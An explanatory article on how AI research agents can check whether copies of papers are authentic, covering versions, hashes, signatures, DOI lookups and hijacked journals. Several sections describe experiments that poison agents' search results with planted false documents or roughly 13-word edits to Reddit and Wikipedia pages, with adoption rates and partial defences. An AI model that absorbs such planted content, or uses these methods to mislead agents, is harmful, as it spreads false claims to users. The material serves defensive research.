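# How AI research agents can tell whether a copy of a source is authentic

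## Copies, versions and the research agents that read them

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan searches, read sources and write a report with citations, over many steps. Companies usually sell these agents as "deep research". When an agent cites a journal article, it may have read a manuscript in a university repository, a snapshot in a web archive, a passage that a search company had stored, or a file on a mirror, which is a site that serves copies of works it is not responsible for. Readers will tend to assume that the agent read the article on the journal's own site.

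Many copies are harmless, but some have lost a decimal point in conversion, some predate a correction, and a few come from people who wanted to change what readers believe. An agent that relies on a faulty copy repeats the fault in its report under the name of the original. Agents do not reliably filter out such material. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which content that the researchers had placed on often-cited platforms later appeared in AI-search answers.

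A copy is authentic if its stated work, version and source are correct and its content is intact. Authenticity does not depend on the quality of the work.

### Works, versions and copies

A work, such as a report of a drug trial, is what the authors produced, considered apart from any particular file. A version is one state of the work's text. A copy is a file or web page that presents some version, and a single work can have thousands of copies.

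*Journal Article Versions (JAV)* (2008), a recommendation from NISO, the American standards body for libraries and publishers, gives standard names to seven stages of a journal article: author's original, submitted manuscript under review, accepted manuscript, proof, version of record, corrected version of record and enhanced version of record. The version of record is the one a publisher formally declares published. An accepted manuscript has passed peer review but has not yet been copy-edited by the publisher, so its wording can differ from the final article even if no one has tampered with it. A preprint, which authors post before peer review, can differ much more. According to NISO's *JAV Revision*, the scheme has aged because preprints have become a major type of publication and publishers now experiment with ways of updating an article after it appears.

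One version can exist in many places at once. NISO's 2006 draft *Journal Article Versions and Relationships* assumed that identical files might legally reside with the publisher, an aggregator and a preservation archive. One web address can also serve different versions in different months. The official copy (often called the canonical copy) is the one served by the publisher or repository responsible for the work, so a byte-for-byte duplicate on a mirror is not the official copy, even though its content is the same. An agent that finds the duplicate has to establish that it matches the official one.

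### From a question to a report

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides a deep research system into query planning, retrieval, memory and answer generation. Several language models usually share this work. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, analyzed two leading open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, and found the same roles in both. In each, a search engine returns pages, and a "searcher" model compresses them into summaries and snippets. A "researcher" model uses these to write notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report.

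An agent's first search can return unofficial copies, because the publisher's page, the repository manuscript and reposts can all appear in the same results. In the March 2025 test behind Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news*, the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. Scholarly indexes don't reliably exclude fake sources either. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, lists more than 400 hijacked journals, which are sham sites that pose as real journals. According to Anna Abalkina, who compiles the list, Google Scholar indexes papers from such sites, and some have got into Scopus, a more selective database.

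An agent that picks the right result may still be unable to open it. In one experiment in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven deep research agents looked for old papers on a heart-muscle protein, and 37% of the real papers they cited were closed or behind a paywall. An agent without a subscription that cites such a paper has presumably seen only an abstract, or a copy from somewhere else. Agents face a similar problem with news sites that block crawlers, as the BBC has done. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Most of the models reached their correct answers through secondary or derivative sources. The study interprets part of the difference in citation rates as compliance with the BBC's rules.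 If that is right, agents that follow such rules are more likely to end up with a second-hand text.

Some agents work from a stored collection, so they don't need to visit the publisher. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) describes how Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, searches snippets of around 500 words from over 12 million open-access papers. Asta may cite one of those snippets, or just the abstract of a paper that a snippet mentions.

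Even an agent that requests a page from its official address may not receive the current version. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own web pages between September and November 2026, asked several AI companies' search services about them, and watched the server logs. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question using a copy of a page fetched for another. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about half an hour, though around 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date even when it had fetched the new page. Anthropic's and xAI's services kept giving the old content for a day or more. After a page had returned an error once, Anthropic's fetcher did not retry it during a window of about 11 hours, long after the page was working again. Of the three companies, only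 Anthropic offers developers an interface that reports when it retrieved a page, and none shows this to ordinary users.

An agent can turn a perfect file into a bad copy when it extracts the text. A PDF stores marks at positions on a page, and software has to guess the words, columns and table cells. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) examined one converted volume of Indian public accounts. The printed interest rate on a set of loans was 11.00 per cent, but the converter put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so an agent that found the right line read 1100. Errors of this size were rare, affecting 11 rows, or 0.09% of the numeric rows. But almost all the detached decimal points were in two tables, so a question about either table carried a serious risk of a wrong answer.

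Scans and photographs make things worse. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gave 58 models the same 1,475 pages as clean images and again as phone photographs, photographed screens and compressed screenshots, and the average score fell by 11.6 points out of 100. The usual scores also hide the errors that matter here, because they average over a whole page. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, show a case where one parser invented a table of percentages and an older metric still gave its output 98.6, the same mark as a parser that had the page right. Their own benchmark penalises a changed number heavily, and the best of the document parsers they tried scored 90.1. (That parser belongs to LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution. The point about averaging doesn't depend on it.)

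Errors can also arise in the writing. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each stage and checked them against the material that stage had been given. Models that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 15% of sentences. AI-Q's researcher, which merges many sources, made mistakes in 71%, counting both unsupported statements and faulty citations. These figures are rough, because a language model did the grading and matched human labels on 76% of a small test set. They still matter for authenticity, because the orchestrator works mostly from notes and is unlikely to notice that a source file was odd, so the natural time to check a copy is when the agent fetches it.

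A working link in an agent's finished report shows where a reader can go now, but not which file the agent read or whether it read that file correctly. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial ones, at least 94% of cited links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time.

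### Four ways a copy can mislead

- A degraded copy has changed by accident, through scanning, conversion or text extraction. The accounts in which 11.00 became 1100 are an example.
- An altered copy presents a real work whose content someone has changed on purpose. In early 2026 the operators of the web archive archive.today reportedly edited their own snapshots of a blog post during a feud with another blogger, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today*.
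- A counterfeit is a document presented as a work, or as coming from a source, that never produced it. Retraction Watch's *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature and other major publishers* (2024) describes papers under the names of real Elsevier journals at sciencedirects.com, a near-perfect imitation of the publisher's sciencedirect.com.
- A stale copy is faithful to a version that the publisher has since corrected, replaced or retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) mentions scholars who are misled because they consult an archived version from before the retraction.

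These categories describe how a copy came to be wrong, which an agent often cannot tell from the copy itself. A wrong digit looks the same whether a scanner or a person introduced it. A stale copy matches the original publication character for character, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. A copy can also fall into more than one category, as when a mirror keeps a bad scan of a paper that the journal later retracted.

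### An invented trial

In this invented example, a 6,000-word article reports a drug trial and gives a hazard ratio of 0.97, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.07. A copy on a mirror is identical except that it gives the ratio as 0.67 in one place.

A hazard ratio compares how fast an event, such as death, occurs in the treated group and in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.97 means a rate 3% lower with the drug. The 95% interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. This one includes 1, so the trial has not shown that the drug has any effect. A ratio of 0.67 would mean that the drug cut the rate by a third, which would be a major finding for most diseases.

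The mirror's copy is either degraded, by a misread 9, or altered, by a deliberate edit, and an agent can't tell which from the number alone. It could still detect the change, because 0.67 lies outside its own interval of 0.88 to 1.07. Statisticians normally compute these intervals on a logarithmic scale, which puts the ratio at the geometric mean of the two ends, and √(0.88 × 1.07) is about 0.97. An agent could work this out from the whole sentence, but not from a snippet that stops after "0.67". The check would also fail if a more careful forger had changed the interval to match.

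### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same bytes always give the same hash. Changing one character of the trial report flips about half of those bits, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. SHA-256 is also designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash as a chosen file. This makes a hash more useful than a file size or word count, which a forger can easily match.

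To check a copy, the agent computes its hash and compares it with a reference value from a source it trusts, such as a hash registry, which lists the hash of each file. A match shows that the copy and the reference file are identical byte for byte, while a mismatch shows only that they differ somewhere. The mirror's 0.67 would cause a mismatch, but so would a harmless download date that the publisher's site stamps on each PDF. The reference value also has to come from somewhere other than the site being checked, because a mirror can post a hash that matches its own altered file. Hashing needs the original bytes, so an agent can't run this check if its fetching tool returns only extracted text.

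A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed or if a different secret key made the signature. Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, work the same way.

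A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly these bytes, but it doesn't identify the holder. A fraudster can generate a key pair in a second and put a valid signature on a counterfeit, so the agent needs independent evidence that the public key belongs to the publisher. Even if it does, anyone who steals the publisher's secret key can sign as the publisher.

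### Unchanged, genuine and true

People often confuse three questions about a file: whether it is unchanged, whether it comes from the source it names, and whether its content is true. An agent can answer the first by comparing the file's hash with a trustworthy reference hash. It can answer the first two by verifying a signature, if it knows who owns the key. Neither check shows whether the content is true.

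The answers can differ even in ordinary cases. A paper on a cloned journal site may be counterfeit even though it is exactly the file that the fraudster uploaded. A retracted article keeps its valid signature because retraction doesn't change the copies people already have. And a copy can fail every technical check but still have the right numbers, for instance when a volunteer has retyped a table correctly.

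A sound official copy of the current version is enough to establish that the article on the invented trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.97, but not that the drug makes little difference to patients. If the investigators had made up their data, the publisher's file would still report 0.97, match its registered hash and carry a valid signature. To check the drug's effect, an agent would need evidence from outside the article, such as another trial of the same drug.

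## How far one false document can move an agent's conclusions

A false document changes an agent's report only if the agent retrieves it and accepts it. Researchers have mostly measured acceptance. They plant false documents where an agent is likely to search, and a single one is often enough to change the agent's conclusion. They know much less about how often agents retrieve such documents in ordinary use.

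### One planted document

For *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues took 100 research tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard test set for these agents, and chose one false conclusion for each. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. Its false conclusion is that the chemistry program Gaussian gained a setting in 2024 that solves the problem automatically, and that 92% of research groups in the field have adopted it. No such setting exists. The researchers checked all 100 conclusions by hand against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature, and did not count a claim as false merely because a web search failed to support it.

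A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion. The documents varied in style (scientific paper, news article, blog, forum post) and in the standing of the institution named as the source, with five institutions at each of three levels. That makes 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the quality checks. All are counterfeits, attributed to invented institutions with realistic-sounding names. They contained false content but no hidden commands to the agent, which would be a different attack called prompt injection.

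The experiment ran two open-source agents, WebThinker and ByteDance's DeerFlow, with three different language models each. The researchers added the documents to the agents' search pool, alongside real web results, without publishing them on the web. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. A language model graded the reports and agreed with human graders on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

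Without a planted document, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did across the six combinations of agent and model. The agents evidently didn't need repetition to accept a claim, since a second document raised the average only to 59.5% and a third to 61.0%, and a fourth and fifth didn't raise it further.

In runs with up to three planted documents per task, Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a planted document, and the share of those tasks in which it then adopted the false conclusion. Multiplying the two gives the overall adoption rate. For WebThinker with the model Intern-S1-Pro, that is 72% × 76.4%, or 55%. With Qwen3.5-397B, it is 98% × 51%, or 50%. Intern-S1-Pro retrieved planted documents less often but adopted their conclusion more often when it did. Across all six combinations, the agents adopted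 the false conclusion in 51% to 81% of the tasks where they had retrieved a planted document.

More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the highest general benchmark score of the three models, but also the highest adoption rate under WebThinker, at 60%.

The researchers also tested one commercial product, Google's Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as the user's own files and left its web search on. When given one false document, Gemini adopted the document's claim in 27% of reports, half the average for the open-source agents. When given three, it did so in 54%. The rates may differ for pages that Gemini finds itself, because an agent might reasonably give more weight to a file its user chose.

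### Style, authority and timing

The form of a document made a large difference to how often reports adopted the false conclusion, even though the generating model had instructions to write equally well for every institution. The table gives the percentage of reports that adopted it, with up to three planted documents per task.

| Planted documents | Open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
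|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper, high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Forum or social post, high-authority institution | 37.5% | 28% |
| Scientific paper, medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Scientific paper, low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |

Papers had the highest adoption rate and posts the lowest in all six open-source combinations. Gemini was much more sensitive to the institution's name, and papers from obscure institutions had almost no effect on it. Neither tendency protects much against a counterfeit, because a forger can imitate the layout of a paper and put a famous institute's name on it with no extra effort.

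Search rank hardly affected adoption, which averaged 66.2% when the planted documents were at the top of a results list and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. Order makes little difference to an agent that reads all ten results on a page, so moving doubtful sources down the list would not have helped these agents.

The timing of the documents mattered far more. Adoption was 40.5% when they appeared in the agent's first search and 44.2% when they could turn up in later searches. It was 85.5% when the researchers added them to the end of the last results list, just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent's later searches can still find material that contradicts or displaces the false evidence after an early exposure. The results for WebThinker fit this explanation. It breaks a task into smaller questions and compresses what it reads, and its adoption rate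 after an early exposure was 27.7%, against 53.3% for DeerFlow. With a last-minute exposure, its rate was 87.7%, slightly higher than DeerFlow's. WebThinker's early advantage therefore seems to come from its further research rather than better judgment of the documents.

### Recognising a false document and still using it

The models could identify these documents as misleading when asked to. Before the experiment, five models with web search judged each document separately, and all five classed all 5,933 as misleading. Three of the five were the models that later ran the agents.

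That perfect score partly reflects how the documents were selected. Zhu and colleagues had a document rewritten whenever any of the five judged it to be real, and dropped it if it never got a unanimous verdict. The score also doesn't measure how many genuine documents the five would have rejected. But selection doesn't explain why the agents behaved so differently. Each of the three models classed every planted document as misleading when judging it in isolation, yet endorsed the false conclusion in at least half of its reports when working as an agent with up to three such documents in the pool. In an ordinary research run, the model is apparently never asked whether a document is misleading.

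The researchers tested two defences with DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The second was an additional agent that checked each claim in the finished report, searched for evidence, and corrected or removed what it could not support. Depending on the model, adoption ranged from 60% to 76% with neither defence, from 37% to 57% with the instruction, and from 20% to 58% with the checking agent.

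Using both defences worked best for two of the models, bringing one of them down to 15%, but with Intern-S1-Pro the combination gave 62%, which was worse than either defence alone. This is probably because the checking agent searched the same pool as the original agent, so it could retrieve the planted documents again and take them as support. A check against something outside that pool, such as the publisher's own records, would avoid this weakness, but the experiment did not include one.

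### A sentence added to a real page

An attacker can mislead agents with a counterfeit paper or by adding a sentence to a page they already use. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined the second method on pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

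One false document can affect many answers because agents repeatedly retrieve the same pages. Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a cable subscription, through three open-source agents. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and the same ones kept appearing when the questions were reworded. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved a single YouTube video for 11 different questions about comparing products. Someone who wants to influence answers on a topic therefore doesn't have to guess what users will ask.

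To test the effect without touching the real web, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the agents' search results. Their software changed the results only when an agent retrieved the chosen page, adding about 13 words that recommended a nonexistent product or business. The experiment is therefore more informative about exposure than one that guarantees the page a place in the results, although the researchers picked the user-written page that each agent had retrieved most often for that topic.

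| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invented product | Share naming it, among runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38% to 51% range in the paper's summary comes from the last column. The middle column's range, 22% to 37%, is closer to what a user would experience. The test is also looser than the one for the planted papers, because it counted any report that contained the invented name, even if the report didn't endorse the product. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so current models might do better.

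In this test, the thirteen false words were about a third of what the agent saw of the page, because Reddit blocks simple page requests and the agents had only the search engine's snippet of around 25 words. The researchers also supplied whole Reddit threads with a longer false passage, of about 130 words, at the end. The false text was then at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, but between 30% and 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread still produced a report naming the invented product.

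False documents had less effect on some topics. Most of the exposed reports from STORM and Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service, but no agent named an invented cryptocurrency in more than 30% of its exposed reports. Zhang and colleagues guess that the models are warier of unknown cryptocurrencies.

Filtering by style did not work. A common defence against planted text is to discard passages to which a language model assigns low probability, since some attacks produce garbled writing. Here the altered snippets were more fluent than the genuine ones, so the filter would have discarded real users' comments and kept the false ones. The finished reports showed no sign of tampering either, because the agent rewrote the planted sentence in its own style and the rest of the report was largely unchanged. Excluding all user-written sites stops the attack but also removes the honest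 advice on those sites.

WARP also shows a limit of comparing copies. If someone adds a false comment to a Reddit thread, the thread on Reddit's own site contains the comment, so an agent that compared its copy with the official one would find no difference.

### Documents that redirect the research

An agent's early reading can also affect what it investigates later. GPT Researcher, another open-source agent, runs a first search to list subtopics, then searches again for each one. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of false documents in that first search. In one run, the user asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that a rival method, sonofusion, was taking over. The agent added sonofusion to its list of subtopics, and its searches on that subtopic brought up more of the planted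 documents.

The study covered 25 questions, with up to five planted documents for each, written to appear to support one another. Each report gets a score for how much of it the false story has taken over. A grading model extracts 30 claims from the report and marks those that match the planted documents. Weights range from 4 for a plain factual claim to 8 for a claim that frames the whole topic, with 7 for a claim about causes. The score is the total weight of the matching claims divided by the total weight of all claims. For example, if a report makes 20 factual claims and 10 causal ones, and 2 of the factual and 3 of the causal claims match, the score is (2×4 + 3×7) ÷ (20×4 + 10×7), or about 19%. The researchers chose the weights themselves rather than deriving them from measurements of readers, though the overall pattern held when they tried other weights.

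When five planted documents had to compete with real web results to be read by the agent, the average score was 26.4%. Forecasts of trends were the most vulnerable, at 35.1%, and comparisons of methods the least, at 14.2%. More rounds of research did not reduce the damage but did change its form. A false story that first appeared as a slant on the topic later appeared as ordinary facts, which readers are less likely to question.

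Pan and colleagues then separated the effect of the list of subtopics from the effect of the documents by keeping the list fixed during later searches. With the list from a run with one planted document, the score was 14.1% whether the later searches could find one planted document or five. With the list from a run with five planted documents, the score was 22.8% when the later searches could find only one and 29.5% when they could find all five. Most of the extra damage therefore came from the subtopics the agent had chosen.

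The two studies differ on whether early or late false documents have more effect because they measured different things. Zhu and colleagues counted whether a report endorsed one particular conclusion, which a late document can easily cause because no research follows it. Pan and colleagues measured how far a story spread through the report, and a story introduced early has more time to spread. This difference probably also explains why additional documents had little effect on the open-source agents in one study and a large effect in the other.

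One defence targeted the list of subtopics by repeating the user's original question to the model each time it planned further research. On a subset of ten questions, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3%, and an independent measure of report quality went up. The defence keeps the agent on the subject but does not remove the false documents, so a fair amount of their content still got through. The agent ran on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Because the simulated search ignored sites' reputations and had no spam filter, Pan and colleagues treat their scores for web search as an upper bound.

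### An invented disease on the real web

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put two blog posts and two preprints on the public web in early 2024. They described "bixonimania", an invented eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. Anyone who read the preprints could have told that they were fake, because the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated outright that it was made up.

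In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions about eyelid colour that did not mention bixonimania. But the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other likelier causes first, Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

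A dermatology article in the journal *Cureus* then cited the fake research and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots treat the disease as better established, because a peer-reviewed journal now named it, but she gave Scientific American no figures. The journal retracted the article on March 30, 2026. The notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the article's authors disagree with it. The preprint server has taken down both preprints.

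In March 2026, two years after the experiment began, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, but a few days later it treated the disease as real, as Futurism reported. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Agents that search the web should now identify the hoax more easily, because it has its own Wikipedia article and plenty of press coverage.

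The episode has gaps as evidence about research agents. Nobody reported how many questions the team asked or how often the chatbots got the answer wrong. It is also unclear whether a given answer came from a live web search or from the model's training data. If it came from training data, the chatbot may not have opened any file, and no check on a copy would have caught the mistake.

The bixonimania hoax helps explain why invented subjects are so effective at misleading agents. Before the hoax became known, a search for "bixonimania" could find little except the planted pages and the work that cited them. The fictitious setting in the Gaussian software is also hard to disprove by searching, because people do not normally write articles to say that a feature doesn't exist. An agent that searches for contradicting evidence will find none, and may take that as a sign that the subject is real.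 It would do better to check a list that should include the subject if it were real, such as the software's documentation.

### How often agents meet such documents

These experiments arguably make the danger look greater than it is. Zhu and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, placed the documents in the agents' search pools themselves, so their results describe what happens once a suitable false document is there. If such a document existed for one research question in 1,000, an adoption rate of 54.7% would corrupt about one report in 1,800. The 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. On the real web, a false page also has to get into the search engine's index, rank well enough for the agent to see it, and survive any moderators.

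The best evidence on exposure comes from the citations of two commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research, which Zhang and colleagues tested on their 176 questions. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). The shares among all the pages they read may be higher, since an agent can read a page without citing it. But the researchers deliberately chose topics where people rely on online communities, so the shares may be lower on other topics. The figures show how often each agent cited pages that a stranger could have edited, not how often those pages were false, and presumably most of them were honest.

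Exposure also depends heavily on the subject. For questions about cancelling a cable subscription, the three open-source agents kept returning to between 8 and 48 user-written pages. For weight-loss supplements there was at most one such page, perhaps because health authorities' sites dominate the results. But the agent was still exposed when Zhang and colleagues used 460 questions from online forums about supplements and similar substances, most of which the US drug regulator had not approved. It retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of these questions, and 10% of its reports named a compound that does not exist.

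People plant such material outside the laboratory too. After an early version of the WARP paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements said they were already dealing with such attempts, and they changed their rules. False pages can last a long time. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed on the Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade. Agents can also pick up counterfeit scholarly sources from the hijacked journals that Google Scholar indexes.

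Chatbots have also used false pages that no researcher planted. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A single case like this shows that chatbots encounter false pages in ordinary use, but we can't estimate from it how often they do.

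None of these experiments used an altered copy of a real paper, such as the trial report in which 0.97 has become 0.67, so their results apply only partly to such copies. An altered copy would have the layout of a paper, which made the planted documents more persuasive, and would name real institutions instead of invented ones. It would also pass a check that the title, authors and journal exist, which stops most counterfeits. But unlike an invented disease, the trial report has a genuine record that an agent can check once it knows which work it has. The official copy still gives 0.97, and an abstract and later articles probably repeat that figure.

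## Identifying the work and finding its official copy

An agent that finds a paper on a mirror should first identify which work the copy presents and who is responsible for that work. It can then fetch the official copy and read that instead. If this succeeds, the agent doesn't have to find out what, if anything, is wrong with the mirror's file.

### Identifiers and registries

Most journal articles published in recent years have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent name such as 10.1128/mbio.01735-25. The part before the slash, called the prefix, always starts with "10" and identifies the organisation that first registered the DOI, usually a publisher. To register a DOI, the publisher gives a registration agency the work's web address and its metadata (details such as the title, authors, journal and date). The DOI links to that address. If the publisher's site moves, the publisher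 updates the address so that the DOI keeps working.

Crossref is the main DOI registration agency for journal articles, while DataCite handles many datasets and repository deposits. Crossref's *REST API* describes free lookups that return the record for a DOI, the agency that registered it, the owner of a DOI prefix, or the journal with a given ISSN (an eight-digit journal identifier). The preprint server arXiv gives papers its own numbers, and PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, gives each entry a PubMed ID.

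### From the identifier to the official copy

1. Find the identifier. It is usually on the first page of a PDF or in the web page's metadata. If there is none, search the registries for the full reference.
2. Look it up with the body that issued it: Crossref or DataCite for a DOI, arXiv for an arXiv number, PubMed for a PubMed ID.
3. Compare the registered title, authors, journal and year with those on the copy.
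4. Follow the identifier to the publisher's or repository's page, and check that the site really belongs to that publisher or repository.
5. Download the work from there and use that file instead of the copy.

In the invented trial, the mirror's PDF has a DOI on its first page. Crossref's record for that DOI lists the same title, authors, journal and year, and the prefix belongs to the journal's publisher. The DOI leads to the publisher's site, where the article gives the hazard ratio as 0.97. The agent cites that figure and discards the mirror's file. The Crossref lookup alone would not have exposed the mirror's false figure of 0.67, because a matching record shows that the work exists but not that the copy is faithful to it.

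### Errors in the lookup

An agent can damage an identifier while extracting it. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDFs. Where the text lacked a space after a DOI, the software treated the DOI and the words after it as one identifier, failed to find it and recorded the citation as fabricated. It also mistook fragments of tables for references. İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations flagged in the first audit.

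A lookup can fail even when the work exists. If Crossref has no record of a DOI, another agency may have one, so Crossref advises checking which agency is responsible for it. Crossref also blocks software for ten seconds at a time if it sends requests too fast. An agent that takes the resulting error to mean "no such work" will reject genuine papers. İlter's second audit recorded "not found" and "not checked" as separate outcomes, and an agent should do the same.

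For a copy without an identifier, Crossref recommends submitting the whole reference as a single query and requesting the best two results. If both have the same score, the match is inconclusive. According to Crossref, adding separate filters for author and date usually makes the search slower and less accurate.

Titles need close comparison because a large trial often produces a protocol, a main report and a later follow-up with nearly the same title, each with its own DOI. İlter's software accepted a title only if it was at least 85% similar to the registered title, letter by letter, and every important word had a close counterpart there. The second condition catches titles that differ in one crucial term.

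Some differences have harmless causes. Authors rename preprints, and an article that appears online in December may have the following year's date in print. Publishers also make mistakes. According to Crossref's *Flies in your metadata (ointment)*, reports of metadata errors are among the most common messages its technical support team receives. A mismatch in one field is therefore a reason to check further, but it isn't enough to reject the copy.

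### When the official copy is out of reach

Publishers often put the official copy behind a paywall or block automated readers. The agent can usually still read the abstract, which for a drug trial normally gives the main result. If it needs more detail, it can look for an accepted manuscript or preprint in a trusted repository.

A repository is trustworthy if it has some control over who deposits what. PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical articles, gets most of its papers from journals, and university repositories mainly hold work by their own staff and students. arXiv does not peer-review papers, but it has moderators and keeps every version. Zenodo, a general repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts uploads from anyone with a free account, so finding a file there is weak evidence of who wrote it.

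The agent should name the version it read in its report, for example "accepted manuscript, read in PubMed Central". Suppose the preprint of the invented trial gives a hazard ratio of 0.95 because the investigators were still waiting for the last patients' data. Reporting 0.95 as the journal's figure would be wrong, even though nobody has tampered with the preprint. If no repository has the paper, the agent can ask the user for a file, try a web archive (which has its own weaknesses), or state that it read only the abstract.

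AI search tools have often failed to find the official copy. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight of them in February 2025 and published the results that March in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, although the researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

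The tools cited republished copies even when the AI company had a deal with the publisher. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid search tool cited syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune articles, and the free version cited an unofficial copy for one. ChatGPT also cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, even though USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler.

The Tow Center did not report how often the tools cited copies overall, and the models it tested are long out of date. Links have improved a great deal since Grok 3 gave links to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers, and nearly all of the leading models' links worked in Onweller and colleagues' 2026 test. But the 2026 study of chatbots as news intermediaries found that they still rely on second-hand text.

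### Hijacked journals

An agent that follows an identifier or a search result to a journal's site has to tell whether the site is genuine. In *Journal hijacking*, Abalkina describes two ways fraudsters take over a journal's identity. Some build a second website for an existing journal and claim it is the real one. This works well for print-only journals, because a search can find only the fake. Others register a domain name that the real journal has let expire. After the Russian Law Journal ceased publication, a fraudster registered its old domain and accepted hundreds of papers in unrelated fields, which Web of Science then indexed. Checking the domain name would not have exposed the fraud, because the domain had belonged to the real journal.

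Indexes can lead an agent to these sites. Abalkina found 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus since 2013. In 33 cases Scopus had indexed the hijackers' papers, in 23 the hijackers had compromised the Scopus link to the journal's homepage, and in 11 both had happened. Scopus later deleted its links to journal homepages, according to Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*.

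The clones of Elsevier and Springer journals would have passed most of the procedure. Retraction Watch (2024) reported that a company called Springer Global Publications, unrelated to Springer Nature, had joined Crossref and registered real DOIs for papers in 13 cloned journals. An agent that looked up one of these DOIs, 10.70706/j.langsci.2025.93178, would have found a Crossref record for a paper in *Language Sciences*. The DOI would then have led it to a convincing copy of the journal's site.

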